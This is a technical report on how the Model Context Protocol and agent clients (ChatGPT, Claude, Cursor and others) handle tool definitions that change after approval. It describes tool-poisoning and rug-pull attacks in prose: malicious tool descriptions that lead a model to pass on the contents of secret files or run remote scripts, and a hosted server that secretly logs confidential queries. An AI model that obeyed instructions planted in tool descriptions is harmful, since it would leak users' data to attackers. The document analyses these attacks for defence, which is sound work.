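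A developer who followed the lower-case sentence would still have to decide whether a user's consent covers a tool that has since changed, because the specification does not define this. Suppose the user permanently allowed `library_hours` in March, and the server rewrites the tool's description in April. If the user consented to the tool by name, the client may go on running it, but if the user consented to the tool as it was in March, the client needs to ask again. The principle that users should understand what each tool does before they authorise it gives some support to the second reading, since nobody can understand a description they have never seen.

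The wording on trust leaves a similar gap. Descriptions of a tool's behaviour, such as annotations, "should be considered untrusted, unless obtained from a trusted server". The tools page makes this a capitalised MUST, but only for annotations such as `readOnlyHint`, so the requirement doesn't cover the `description` field, which the attacker rewrote in the WhatsApp demonstration. The specification also doesn't define what makes a server trusted or how long that trust lasts. A client that trusts every server from the moment the user installs it can comply with the rule and still be exposed to a rug pull.

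The Model Context Protocol tools page for July also recommends that a person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call. Applications SHOULD make clear which tools the model can use and SHOULD ask the user to confirm operations. The page leaves interface design to developers, so a client could arguably follow all of this advice by showing tool names and asking before each call, without ever displaying a tool's description, even after it changes.

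### What changed in July 2026

The July revision was meant mainly to make hosted servers easier to run at scale. Operators run many copies of a busy server, and under the older rules a client's requests had to keep going to the copy that held its session. Now each request includes all the client information the server needs, so any copy can answer it.

Two proposals made most of these changes. SEP-2575 removed the opening handshake, and Alexander's proposal, SEP-2567, removed sessions. Alexander reports that 90% of the 1,000 open-source servers in an automated survey did not use session identifiers in their own code, so most developers had little to rewrite.

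Without sessions, a tool list MAY still change over time, but it MUST NOT vary between connections or as a side effect of other requests. The database server in Alexander's example now has to offer all three tools from the start, and `query` returns an error until the model connects to a database. A server MAY still give different lists to users with different access rights. It can also change the list for everyone by releasing a new version, which Alexander's proposal deliberately does not restrict.

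Deadbugz would break the rule on side effects, because it changed its definitions in response to tool calls, but the rule is unlikely to have deterred its author. A client that receives a new definition after a third call also can't tell whether the calls caused the change or the developer happened to release an update then. The rule does remove one innocent explanation for a list that changes right after a tool call, which is that the server legitimately changes its list in response to calls.

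Clients now receive notifications only if they request them. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) page, a client opens a long-lived stream with a `subscriptions/listen` request that specifies which kinds of change notification to send. The server MUST NOT send any other kind. It MUST first acknowledge the subscription and list the kinds it agrees to send, which may be fewer than the client requested.

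A subscription lasts only as long as the stream. If a local server crashes and restarts, the client MUST subscribe again, because the server keeps no record of earlier subscriptions. The July revision also removed the ability to redeliver missed messages over a web connection, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. A client that was disconnected when a tool changed may never receive the notification, so it is safer for the client to fetch the list again after reconnecting.

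For clients without a subscription, the revision relies on caching, which means keeping a copy of a response and reusing it. Every complete response to `tools/list` MUST now include two fields, `ttlMs` and `cacheScope`. The first gives the lifetime of the copy in thousandths of a second ("ttl" stands for "time to live"), so a value of 300,000 means five minutes. The Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) page sets out what a client does with it:

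- Until the lifetime runs out, the client SHOULD treat its copy as fresh. It MAY fetch the list sooner if it suspects a change, for instance because a tool call failed unexpectedly.
- Afterwards, it SHOULD fetch the list again the next time it needs it. It SHOULD NOT use the lifetime as a timer for fetching in the background.
- If it tries to fetch the list and the attempt fails, it MAY carry on with the old copy.

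The lifetime is a hint, and the server MAY change its tools before the lifetime expires. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* guide, servers built with the official Python development kit send a lifetime of zero by default. When the lifetime is zero, a client MAY fetch the list every time it needs it.

The `cacheScope` field controls whether users can share a cached copy of the tool list. Many companies route their employees' agents through a gateway, a program that sits between the clients and the servers. If a server marks its list as "public", the gateway MAY give the same copy to everyone. If the list is "private", the gateway MUST NOT share the copy between users with different credentials. Sharing avoids many repeated requests, but a gateway that fetches a malicious definition once can pass it to the whole company.

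If its tools haven't changed, a server SHOULD list them in the same order each time so that clients and model providers can reuse earlier work. A stable order also helps clients that compare lists, since a reordered list is easy to mistake for a changed one.

| | Up to November 2025 | From July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the list | MAY happen during a connection | MAY happen over time, but MUST NOT depend on the connection or on other requests |
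| Notifications | A server that declared `listChanged` SHOULD send them | The same, but only to clients that subscribed |
| Lifetime of a copy | No rule | Servers MUST give one, and clients SHOULD respect it |
| Order of the tools | No rule | Servers SHOULD keep it the same |
| Asking the user again | No rule | No rule |

Both columns still apply in practice. A server MAY support both old and new clients, and a new client can fall back to the older rules when it connects to an older server. If a server sends no lifetime, the client SHOULD assume it is zero.

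### A definition that changes after two minutes

Suppose two clients fetch the tool list of the imaginary library server at noon, and the server gives the list a five-minute lifetime. Only one client has subscribed to changes. At 12:02 the server's developer rewrites the description of `library_hours`, and the server notifies its subscribers. Each client's user asks about opening times at 12:03 and again at 12:06.

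| Time | Subscribed client | Client without a subscription |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Fetches the list and keeps a copy | Fetches the list and keeps a copy |
| 12:02 | Receives the notification, drops its copy and fetches the new definition | Receives nothing |
| 12:03 | Gives the model the new description | Gives the model the old description |
| 12:05 | Still has a fresh copy, which lasts until 12:07 | Its copy expires, but it does not fetch another yet |
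| 12:06 | Gives the model the new description | Fetches the list and gives the model the new description |

The client without a subscription is a few minutes behind in this example, but the delay could be much longer. If its user closed the laptop at 12:04 and came back on Monday, the client would fetch the new definition on Monday. Until then, the model would work from the old description while the server ran its current code. An honest update can cause errors this way. If the developer had renamed the `branch` input, for example, the call at 12:03 might fail, and the client could respond by fetching the list early.

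Neither user makes a decision anywhere in the table. Both clients follow the rules fully, and both give the model a description that nobody has approved. If the new description were malicious, the subscribed client would be worse off, because the attacker's text would reach its model at 12:03 instead of 12:06. The notification and caching rules exist to keep the client's copy up to date, which doesn't help the user when the new definition is poisoned.

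The only malicious server McCaffrey's proposal considers is one that sets an excessively long lifetime so that clients keep outdated lists. It rates the risk as minimal because clients can ignore the hint. That seems fair for this case, but in a rug pull the danger usually comes from the new list. A long lifetime could still help an attacker who sends a malicious definition only briefly, because the victim's client would keep using it after the server switched back.

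A server can split a long tool list into pages, and the client caches each page separately, with its own lifetime. If the tools change between fetches, the client may end up with a mix of old and new definitions, and tools may appear twice or go missing. A client that needs a consistent list SHOULD fetch all the pages again from the beginning. A client checking the whole list against what the user approved would have to do this too.

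### When the server stays silent

The server in the example notified the subscribed client of the change at 12:02. A hostile server can avoid sending this notification by not declaring `listChanged`, by leaving tool changes out of its acknowledgement, or by accepting the subscription and then never sending anything. The last of these goes against a SHOULD, but the client cannot detect it. The client would pick up the new definition at 12:06, like the one in the right-hand column.

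A developer can easily change a server's tools without announcing it. In the official Python SDK, one command adds a tool and another, `notify_tools_changed()`, announces the change, as an example in the Model Context Protocol project's guide shows. A developer who wants to hide the change can leave out the second command. Honest developers will sometimes forget it too, so a client can't treat an unannounced change as proof of an attack. An attacker may also choose to announce a change, because the announcement gets the new description to the model sooner.

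Even when a server reports a change accurately, the notification indicates only that the tool list has changed. It doesn't name the tool or include the old or new text. To find out what changed, the client must fetch the list and compare it with a copy it kept.

MCP permits clients to compare every tool list they receive with the approved one and provides everything they need to do so, but doesn't require it. The comparison works even when a server doesn't announce a change, because a new definition can reach the model only through the client.

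### The search for a re-approval rule

Such a rule could also appear outside the sections on notifications and caching. The July tools page ends with security advice for clients, which SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show a tool's inputs before sending them, check results before passing them to the model, and log tool use. The advice does not mention changed definitions. The Model Context Protocol project's SEP-2575 also has a short security section, which covers authentication but not approval.

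*Security Best Practices*, the Model Context Protocol's separate guidance, covers approval when a client connects to a new server. If the client lets users install a local server with one click, it MUST first show them the exact command in full and get their explicit approval. The guidance has no matching rule for a server whose tools change later.

MCP's sign-in rules tie a decision to an exact value and invalidate the decision if that value changes, but MCP has no equivalent rule for tool definitions. Some tool servers act as go-betweens for another company's service and send the user's browser to a particular web address after sign-in. Such a server MUST check that this address exactly matches the one on record, and MUST reject the request if the address has changed without a new registration. Under the July revision, a client MUST also register again when the service that issues its credentials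 changes.

A client can't rely on the server's version number either, because an attacker can rewrite every tool without changing it. Under the July rules, a server SHOULD include its name and version with each result. But the protocol's schema describes these as unverified claims by the server, and clients SHOULD NOT rely on them for security decisions.

No later release has added a re-approval rule. The draft of the next revision, on the Model Context Protocol project's website, also lacks one and keeps the same wording on list changes and untrusted annotations. In late November, the protocol's log of changes since July had only two entries, one about a sign-in standard and one restoring a data field that the July revision had dropped by mistake.

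In late November 2026, the Model Context Protocol's index of enhancement proposals listed no accepted or final proposal for tool digests, tool versions or re-approval. Contributors have proposed such additions, notably SEP-1575 and SEP-1766, but neither was in the index. The closest final proposals cover the format of tool names and the security of local installation.

SEP-3415, the Events extension, probably leaves tool list changes alone. It dates from October and was final by late November. Extensions are optional additions to MCP, and this one covers ways for a server to alert clients to events without waiting for a request. An earlier charter for the Model Context Protocol working group on events excluded changes to existing notifications, including the list-changed notification, unless they related to that kind of alert. Even if the extension did give clients another way to learn about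 a changed tool, they would still have to decide whether to ask the user.

### Why the maintainers leave trust to clients

The maintainers argue that a protocol can't check what happens inside an application. The 2025 specification acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce its consent principles, and the technology news site TechInformed reports that this acknowledgement is still in the latest version.

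The maintainers gave fuller reasons in a March 2026 Model Context Protocol blog post about annotations. When annotations were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". A server can label a tool as read-only even though the tool deletes files. The maintainers chose to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. For guarantees, they recommend controls that work even if the server's labels are false, such as a sandbox or limits on network access.

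They also observe that the same claim deserves different treatment in different deployments. A company that runs its own tool servers behind a login has good reason to believe what they send, while someone who installs an unknown server from the internet does not. The client, or the company that manages it, has the information to distinguish these situations, and protocol designers don't.

These are good reasons not to base security on a server's description of itself, but weaker reasons for having no rule about changed definitions, which the blog post does not discuss. A client can use `readOnlyHint` safely only if it knows whether the hint is accurate. But it can check whether a description matches the one the user approved by comparing the two texts, without trusting the server.

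MCP could require clients to ask for approval again after a tool's definition changes, even though it couldn't enforce the requirement. It can't enforce its rule on one-click installation either, since a server never sees the dialog that the client displays. The project still made that rule a MUST, presumably because a written requirement gives developers something to build to and lets users object when a client ignores it. A requirement to ask again could work in the same way.

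Its main drawback would be the number of prompts. An agent that runs from a script at night has no user present to approve a change, so it would have to stop or continue with the old definition, which may no longer work. The maintainers describe MCP's users as divided on this. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer to rely on sandboxes, while businesses want more information about tools than MCP now provides. A single rule for both groups would have to let administrators approve changes for other users, and perhaps exempt minor changes.

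A Model Context Protocol interest group on security lists changes to tools after approval among its topics. It asks whether such changes should be treated as a versioning issue, as grounds for re-approval, or as security events.

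## What do agent clients do when an approved definition changes?

MCP leaves re-approval to the client, and the main clients handle it differently. ChatGPT keeps a copy of the approved tool definitions and uses it until an administrator or OpenAI's own checks accept a new one. As far as their documentation shows, Claude's apps and Claude Code accept whatever definitions the server currently returns. Cursor does too, though a bug often delays the update.

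The table gives the date or version each answer applies to. "Not documented" means the vendor's pages on tool changes and approvals don't cover the point. A dash means an answer would need vendor documentation outside this comparison.

| Client | Fetches a new list during a session? | Keeps the approved definitions? | Shows what changed? | Asks again? | Tools set to run automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
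| ChatGPT, server added by a company (late 2026) | Only when an administrator refreshes it | Yes | Yes, to the administrator | Yes, the administrator | New tools start switched off; altered tools not documented |
| ChatGPT, public plugin (November 2026) | No, OpenAI scans the server daily | Yes | Yes, to the developer | Not the user; OpenAI's checks decide | New tools wait for approval; altered tools not documented |
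| Claude apps (July to December 2026) | On the next connection | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |
| Claude Code (late 2026) | Yes, after a notification | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Permission follows the tool's name |
| Cursor (3.12.17 to 3.17.8) | Unreliable; needs a full restart | Only a working copy, which it overwrites | Not documented | Not documented | Permission follows the name of the tool or server |
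| VS Code with Copilot (late 2026) | Needs a reload or restart, according to Zapier | — | — | — | A saved approval covers later matching calls |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shares a plugin directory with ChatGPT, so the second row presumably applies to plugins that Codex users install from there. The table omits servers that people add to Codex themselves. It also omits Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, for the same reason that some cells contain dashes.

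### ChatGPT's frozen definitions

A company can connect ChatGPT to a tool server of its choice. An administrator tests the server and publishes it to the staff. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT from then on uses a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and inputs. If the server's developer later rewrites a tool's description, the model still receives the old one.

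An administrator updates the snapshot by pressing a Refresh button. ChatGPT then fetches the current list of tools and shows changes to existing ones as a diff, which marks removed and added text. New tools start switched off. OpenAI describes the diff and the switches for its Enterprise and Edu plans. Business plan administrators can also refresh the list, but OpenAI doesn't mention the same switches for them on the page.

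This would have interrupted the WhatsApp demonstration, because the malicious description would have waited until an administrator looked at it.

The drawback is that the snapshot goes out of date. Suppose the developer of `library_hours` renames the `branch` input to `location`. ChatGPT keeps sending `branch`, and the calls fail. Adding an optional input would probably cause no trouble. The employee who gets the error sees no suggestion to update the tool, and ChatGPT doesn't alert the administrator. Shay-NoodleSeed asked for update prompts and administrator alerts on OpenAI's developer forum (*MCP App updates / notification*), and the reply described their absence as a known limitation.

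Administrators will therefore often learn of a change when a colleague complains that something has stopped working, and under that pressure they are less likely to read the new definition carefully. An attacker can create this situation on purpose by making the server reject the old inputs, so that the administrator presses Refresh in a hurry.

OpenAI has a different procedure for public plugins, which anyone can install from its directory. It uses "plugin" to mean a package that can include a connection to a hosted tool server. A review team tests each plugin before it first appears in the directory. In *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI asks the developer for a test account, a video, five requests that the plugin should handle and three that it should not.

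After publication, OpenAI scans the server once a day, or sooner if the developer requests it. Its automated checks judge each changed tool separately:

- If a change passes, the new definition goes live without a further submission.
- If the checks flag a change to an existing tool, users keep the last approved definition. The developer sees the "Held update" and the "Live definition", and can fix the tool or appeal to the review team.
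- A new tool stays unavailable until it has approval.
- A tool that the developer has deleted disappears after the next scan.

So a rewritten description can reach users after only automated checks, whereas a review team checked the original. OpenAI seems to have been stricter before. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez described changing one tool description shortly after publication and finding that ChatGPT still used the old one. Someone replied on the forum that any change to a tool's name, description or inputs needed a new version and a new review. Daily scans save honest developers a lot of waiting, but they also apply the lighter check at the stage when a rug pull happens. The guide doesn't list the tests an update has to pass.

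According to a reply in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*, OpenAI locks the tool list, but calls still go to the developer's live server, which isn't frozen.

The company snapshot may also miss some of the text that a server sends to the model. A server can send general instructions on how to use its tools together, and ChatGPT has read these since May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. OpenAI's description of the snapshot mentions tools and inputs but not these instructions. If the snapshot leaves them out, a server could change the instructions without altering any tool, and the administrator's diff would be empty.

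### Claude's connectors

Anthropic calls the services that users link to Claude "connectors". Its directory held more than 950 MCP servers in July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

A developer whose connector is in the directory can change its tools without asking Anthropic. The July version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said that the developer updates the server, there is "no scheduled re-review", and Claude picks up the new tools on its next connection. By December, Anthropic had removed the remark about re-review but still told developers they didn't need to resubmit anything to change their tools. It did not announce any new check.

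Zapier, whose hosted server connects agents to other business software, tells its customers that Claude Desktop refreshes its tool list within a few hours, or immediately after a restart.

The same directory does check other changes. It scans every new version of a Claude plugin, which is a package of files, just as it scanned the first. If a version fails, the directory keeps serving the previous one. The tool names on a connector's directory page are also subject to review. A developer who adds a tool to a connector therefore needs Anthropic's approval to list it on that page, but not to send its description to the model.

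Anthropic can hold back a plugin more easily than a connector because a plugin is a set of files it can copy, while a connector runs on someone else's machine. OpenAI's directory shows that a platform can still save a hosted server's definitions and use the saved copy.

Anthropic labels connectors by how closely it has reviewed them. A new submission gets an automatic scan and normally enters the directory as "Community". Anthropic then selects some of the more useful ones for "Verified" status, for which reviewers try out each tool. Anthropic hasn't reviewed "Custom" servers, which users add by web address. It warns that verification is not a security audit and that a developer can change the tools afterwards. The checkmark next to a connector's name therefore reflects what reviewers found when they tested it and doesn't cover later changes.

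Anthropic advises users to watch for unexpected changes in how a tool behaves. This advice is hard to follow because Anthropic's pages on connectors describe no feature that would show users when a definition has changed.

### Do clients still ignore list-changed notifications?

Developers have complained that clients ignore a server's notification that its tools have changed. The blog post *tools/listChanged Is a Bug, Not a Feature* describes sending the notification to Claude Code and having to reconnect by hand before the new tools appeared. A request on Cursor's forum, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, describes a small server built to test this. The server started with one tool, `trigger_refresh`, and added a second, `hello_world`, when the model called the first. In Cursor's command-line program, the second tool stayed unavailable until the user restarted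 the session. The request reports the same result in Claude Code.

For Claude Code, these reports appear to be out of date. Anthropic states in its current documentation that Claude Code fetches the new list when a notification arrives, without reconnecting, in both scripts and interactive sessions. An unattended agent can therefore receive a rewritten description halfway through a job.

Some changes will still arrive late. With servers that use the July revision of MCP, Claude Code receives notifications over a stream that it holds open. If the stream keeps closing within ten seconds, Claude Code reopens it three times and then gives up for that connection. If the stream lasts longer but closes repeatedly, as often happens with some kinds of cloud hosting, Claude Code reopens it five times in an hour and then waits about six hours before trying again. The user keeps the old list until then,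 unless they reconnect.

Claude Code also has an optional cache that saves a hosted server's tool list between sessions. At the next start, the model gets the saved list, and Claude Code contacts the server only when the model calls one of its tools. The cache's documented purpose is to avoid connecting to every server at startup, though the saved list could also serve as a record of what the user accepted.

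In *MCP server regression*, a bug report on Cursor's forum, Chris Drake wrote that version 3.12.17 kept using an old tool list even after he disconnected and reconnected a hosted server. A Cursor employee replied that the program keeps a copy of the list on purpose but should discard it on reconnection, and suggested sending a list-changed notification. Drake tried this and it had no effect, although it had worked on most older releases he had tested. The employee accepted this as a new fault and advised fully restarting Cursor. Drake went back to version 3.11.25 instead.

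Another user in the thread found a related fault in version 3.17.8. Cursor stores each tool's definition in a separate file. When it reconnects, it seems to add and update these files but not delete the ones for tools the server has withdrawn, so the agent's catalogue can include tools that no longer exist.

Ignoring list-changed notifications delays a rug pull but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the library server sends a notification on Monday afternoon and the client ignores it. The model uses the old description for the rest of the day. When the user starts the client on Tuesday morning, it connects, sends `tools/list` and receives the new description. Unless the client compares the two descriptions, it accepts the new one just as it accepted the first.

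Like a long cache lifetime, the delay can even help the attacker, because the model keeps reading a malicious description after the server has withdrawn it. Cursor's leftover files could prolong this. A call to a deleted tool would presumably fail, but the tool's description might still influence how the model uses other tools.

The people who report these faults mostly want changes to take effect sooner. Drake's bug report asks Cursor to "Never cache mcp responses!" Contributors to the earlier forum request wanted servers to start with one small tool and add the rest when needed, which saves space in the model's context, or to reveal a user's tools only after login. (The July revision rules out lists that change in response to a call, but clients still connect to older servers.) Nobody in either thread asks to review changes before they reach the model. If a vendor added a re-approval prompt,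 it would further slow a process that its most vocal users already find too slow.

### Tools that run without asking

A changed description is most dangerous when the user has switched off the prompts for individual calls, because nobody then sees the inputs.

Cursor lets users list the MCP tools that may run without approval. According to Cursor's *permissions.json reference*, a team can keep such a list in its shared project so that colleagues inherit it. An entry can name one tool or use an asterisk to cover every tool on a server, as a Cursor employee explained in *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls*. A rewritten tool therefore keeps its permission, as it does under Claude Code's rules, and an asterisk also covers tools added to the server later.

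Removing the altered tool from the list isn't enough, because its description can still influence calls to other tools, as it did in the WhatsApp demonstration. The permissions that matter are those of tools that can send, delete or publish something, whichever server they come from.

In Claude's apps, the owner of a company account can set a tool, or a whole category such as tools that only read data, to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". In its guide to these settings, Anthropic doesn't explain whether "Always allow" still applies after a tool's definition changes, or whether a tool the developer adds later takes on its category's setting. If it does, an owner who allows all the read-only tools also allows any future ones.

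Since June 2026, OpenAI has let ChatGPT users choose whether connected apps ask for permission every time, only before making changes, or only before important changes. ChatGPT may also block some especially risky actions. Even on the most relaxed setting, a user could see a prompt before an altered tool did something serious. That prompt would be about the action, and the documentation doesn't indicate that it would mention the new definition.

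### Review by a platform or approval by each user

When OpenAI holds back a suspicious description, it protects everyone who has installed the plugin without requiring them to read anything. This is a considerable advantage over asking each user, because people tend to click through frequent prompts.

But a platform checks tools against its own rules, and users may object to changes that those rules allow. Suppose `library_hours` gains an optional input for the user's home address, so that it can find the nearest branch. The feature is reasonable and might well pass an automated check, but a law firm that handles witness protection cases would still want to know about it. If only the platform reviewed the change, the firm's staff would find out after the model had started sending addresses to the library.

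The administrator of a company workspace is better able to judge, because they see the diff and know what the firm considers confidential. OpenAI leaves it to the company to vet such servers, so the protection depends on how patiently the administrator reviews them, and a small business may have nobody who knows what to look for in a tool description.

If an automated check wrongly passes a malicious description, all of the plugin's users can receive it. When users approve changes individually, some will refuse, and one who complains publicly may warn the rest. It is unclear how many would notice a problem, though, because the description is written to persuade a model and can look dull and technical to a person.

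Platform review also covers only the connectors in the platform's directory. Anthropic notes that directory connectors use the same technology as those users add themselves, and that anyone who knows a connector's address can add it directly. A client that compared definitions itself would cover both kinds, and this could be combined with a platform's checks. OpenAI's system already stores the old and new text, so it could show users the difference when a held update goes live, perhaps only for tools that can change or send data.

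### The seven-client study

*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) is the broadest comparison of how clients respond to malicious tool descriptions. It reports tests from November 2025 of Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI, the VS Code coding assistants Cline and Continue, and Langflow, a visual program for building AI workflows.

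The researchers connected each client to a server with malicious tools and made ordinary requests, such as adding two numbers. The tools' descriptions contained instructions for one of four attacks: reading secret files and passing on their contents in an extra input, recording every use of other tools, displaying a link to an attacker's site, and downloading and running a script. They rated a result "safe" if the client or its model prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if it succeeded undetected.

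| Client | Secret files | Recording tool use | Misleading link | Remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cursor | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Cline | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Continue | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |

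Cursor did far worse than the other clients. The order of the others is less clear than the study's conclusions suggest. Huang and colleagues name Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure, partly because both warned users well. Judged only by their grades, Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI equalled Claude Desktop and did better than Cline, which ran the script when explicitly told to. Some of the safe grades also had little to do with security. Claude Code and Gemini CLI passed the link test because they run in a text terminal, which could not display the attack's disguised link.

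The comparison also partly reflects which models the clients used. Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Continue used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Cline used it along with a second model. Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Langflow used an older Claude model, and Cursor used whichever models its default setting selected. Huang and colleagues attribute many of the blocked attacks to the model's refusal rather than to anything in the client. Cursor might have scored better with a different model, and all the clients have since moved to newer models. Cursor itself has also gone from version 1.6 to at least 3.17.

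The study did not test changes made after approval. The malicious text was in the tool descriptions from the first connection, so a "safe" grade means that something resisted the text once it had arrived. The grade doesn't show whether the client would have noticed the same text replacing a harmless description later. The study also found that five of the seven clients accepted tool descriptions without examining them, and the other two made only basic checks. A client that doesn't inspect a description when the user adds the server is unlikely to inspect its replacement.

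Two other experiments from 2026 come closer, but neither clearly tests how a commercial client responds to a changed definition. MCPSecBench ran a rug pull against newer versions of Cursor and Claude Desktop, but its server may have changed only its behaviour and not its definitions. Rashidi changed a definition after approval, but used a client he had written himself. The remaining example is Invariant Labs' demonstration of April 2025, in which a commercial client accepted a rewritten description without asking for approval again.

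Testing the current clients would take little effort, because it requires neither an attack nor a judgement about how a model behaved. A tester could approve a harmless tool, change one sentence of its description, reconnect, and see whether the client prompts the user about the change. Repeating the test with a new input, a new tool, and a tool that is set to run automatically would fill most of the gaps in the comparison.

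## What if a hosted server changes what it does but not what it says?

A client that asked for re-approval after every edit to a tool's definition would still miss new code on a hosted server. The operator can replace the code at any time without changing a character of the `tools/list` response. A digest of the definition would also stay the same, because the client computes it only from that text.

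Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, point out that nothing in a `tools/call` message identifies the code that will handle it, so the call gives the client nothing more to check. They compared real releases that shared the same definition. One pair came from DBHub, a database server with a read-only mode. Release 0.22.2 let a certain call alter the database even in that mode, while release 0.22.6 refused the same call in all five runs. The newer release is safer, but an operator who went back to the older one would remove the protection without changing the definition the client receives.

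Checking calls more strictly doesn't help either. *ToolContractGate* (2026) describes a program that compares each call with a trusted record of the tool. If the software behind a tool started writing records but the tool kept its name, inputs and read-only label, its calls could still pass. A user can't look the change up in the MCP registry, a public catalogue of servers, either. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the registry keeps no versions of tool definitions, let alone of the code on a hosted server.

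### A document search that keeps the queries

Suppose a law firm connects its agent to a hosted server with one tool, `search_documents`, whose only input is a `query`. The firm gives the server an account on its document store. At first the server returns the matching passages and discards the query. In June the server's operator adds a line of code that saves every query with the firm's name and the time.

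A lawyer then asks the agent what the firm has on file about Harbour Foods, an imaginary company that a client secretly plans to buy. The model sends "Harbour Foods takeover" as the query, and the server returns the right passages, just as it would have in May. The server's operator now also knows that the firm is looking into an unannounced takeover. The `postmark-mcp` package did something similar, although its users ran it themselves.

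In this example the server misuses data that it needs to do its job, and the client can't observe the misuse. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a client normally receives a tool's result but not the record of what the program did to produce it. Usually only whoever runs the server can see that record.

The server could instead return false or manipulative results. These do reach the client, so it could in principle detect them. *TrustShiftProbe* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes servers that return an empty list, reverse the meaning of an answer, or supply genuine data about the wrong company. All of these results can be in the format the client expects. A lawyer who reads "no matching documents" has no reason to doubt it unless they remember a document that should have matched.

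The model may not doubt a false result from the changed server. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) reports a small experiment with Claude Opus 5. The model adopted a false code in 14 of 24 trials when the code arrived as a tool result, but in none of the 22 trials that could be scored when it appeared as a plain statement in an earlier assistant message. The task was artificial, so the exact rates probably don't apply to other work.

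Finally, the server could use the access it already has to take extra actions, such as downloading the firm's whole archive or deleting a contract. None of this would be visible to the client, because the server contacts the document store directly. The firm might find these actions in the store's access log, if it keeps one and checks it.

### How often descriptions and code disagree

Two studies from 2026 measured how often a server's description doesn't match its code. Both examined each server only once, so they didn't measure changes after approval.

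In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. For each tool, their program collected the description and the code that a call would run, following links to other functions up to three steps away. It then prompted a language model with two opposite questions: whether the description and code agreed, and whether they conflicted. The model missed many mismatches when given only the first question and reported too many when given only the second. If the two answers contradicted each other, a further prompt was used to decide between them.

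The program found mismatches in 1,907 tools, which is 9.93% of all the tools and 11.2% of the 17,030 that had descriptions to check. It found at least one mismatched tool on 35% of the servers.

Few of these tools had a problem like the law firm's. The most common fault, at 35.4% of mismatches, was a description that included something the code didn't do. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8% of mismatches, or just under 3% of the tools checked, and included heavy disk use as well as data leaks. In one leak, a tool that supposedly converted PDF files locally uploaded them to an outside service.

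Shi and colleagues checked 400 of the program's verdicts by hand to estimate its error rate, half on tools it had flagged and half on tools it had cleared. Eight of the flagged tools were fine, and five of the cleared ones had mismatches. The researchers report this as 96% precision (the share of flagged tools that really are mismatched) and 97.46% recall (the share of real mismatches that the program finds).

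The recall figure is probably too high for the full collection, where the program cleared about eight tools for every one it flagged. If it wrongly cleared 2.5% of the 15,123 tools it cleared, as it did in the sample, it missed about 380 mismatches and correctly found about 1,830. Recall would then be about 83%, and about 13% of the tools checked would be mismatched. This estimate is rough because it is based on only five errors.

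*Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered more servers, 10,240, and found substantial mismatches in about 13% of them. The similar percentage is a coincidence, because Li and colleagues counted servers rather than tools, compared the code with project documentation such as README files, and ignored documented behaviour that the code did not carry out. They give no error rate. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description, their version caught 90 of 197 known mismatches, though the original program may have done better.

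Neither study can separate dishonesty from carelessness. A developer who starts saving queries to find out why searches fail, and forgets to update the description, creates the same mismatch as one who saves them to spy on users. Shi and colleagues list outdated documentation and gradual feature changes among the ordinary causes of such mismatches.

Both methods also need the source code. The law firm may not have access to its search provider's code, and even if the provider publishes some, the firm can't tell by reading it whether the server runs that code.

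### Limiting what the server can do and learn

Without access to the code, the firm can limit the possible damage, test the server from outside, or demand proof of which code is running. The table shows how well each defence works against the three kinds of misbehaviour.

| Defence | Keeping copies of queries | False results | Extra actions in the document store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | No effect | No effect | Block whatever the account isn't allowed to do |
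| Sending less data | Reduces what the operator learns | No effect | No effect |
| Monitoring results | Reveals nothing | May reveal them | Reveals nothing unless results change |
| Repeated test calls | Reveal nothing | Reveal them on the inputs tested | Reveal nothing unless results change |
| Published source or builds alone | Show what the operator claims to run | The same | The same |
| Hardware attestation with a reproducible build | Reveals a change in the attested code | The same | The same |

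Narrow credentials are the most dependable limit on extra actions. *MCP-38* lists tools that request broader access than they need as a separate threat. If the firm's account for the server has read-only access to one folder, the document store will block a deletion whatever code the operator runs. But the server can still copy everything in that folder, and the firm can't tell from the credentials whether it does.

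The sandboxes and network limits that the Model Context Protocol project recommends help less with a hosted server. A sandbox on the lawyer's laptop can't restrict a program running on someone else's machine. The firm's network rules can stop the agent from contacting unknown addresses, but they can't stop the server's operator from passing on a query it has already received.

To limit what the operator learns, the firm has to act before the query leaves. The client could block queries that contain names from a confidential list, or the model could leave out the company's name and search for "food industry takeovers". Omitting the name would make the results less precise, and some searches are useless without it. A prompt before each call would not warn the lawyer of the change, because the query would look no more suspicious in June than in May.

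### Monitoring results and making test calls

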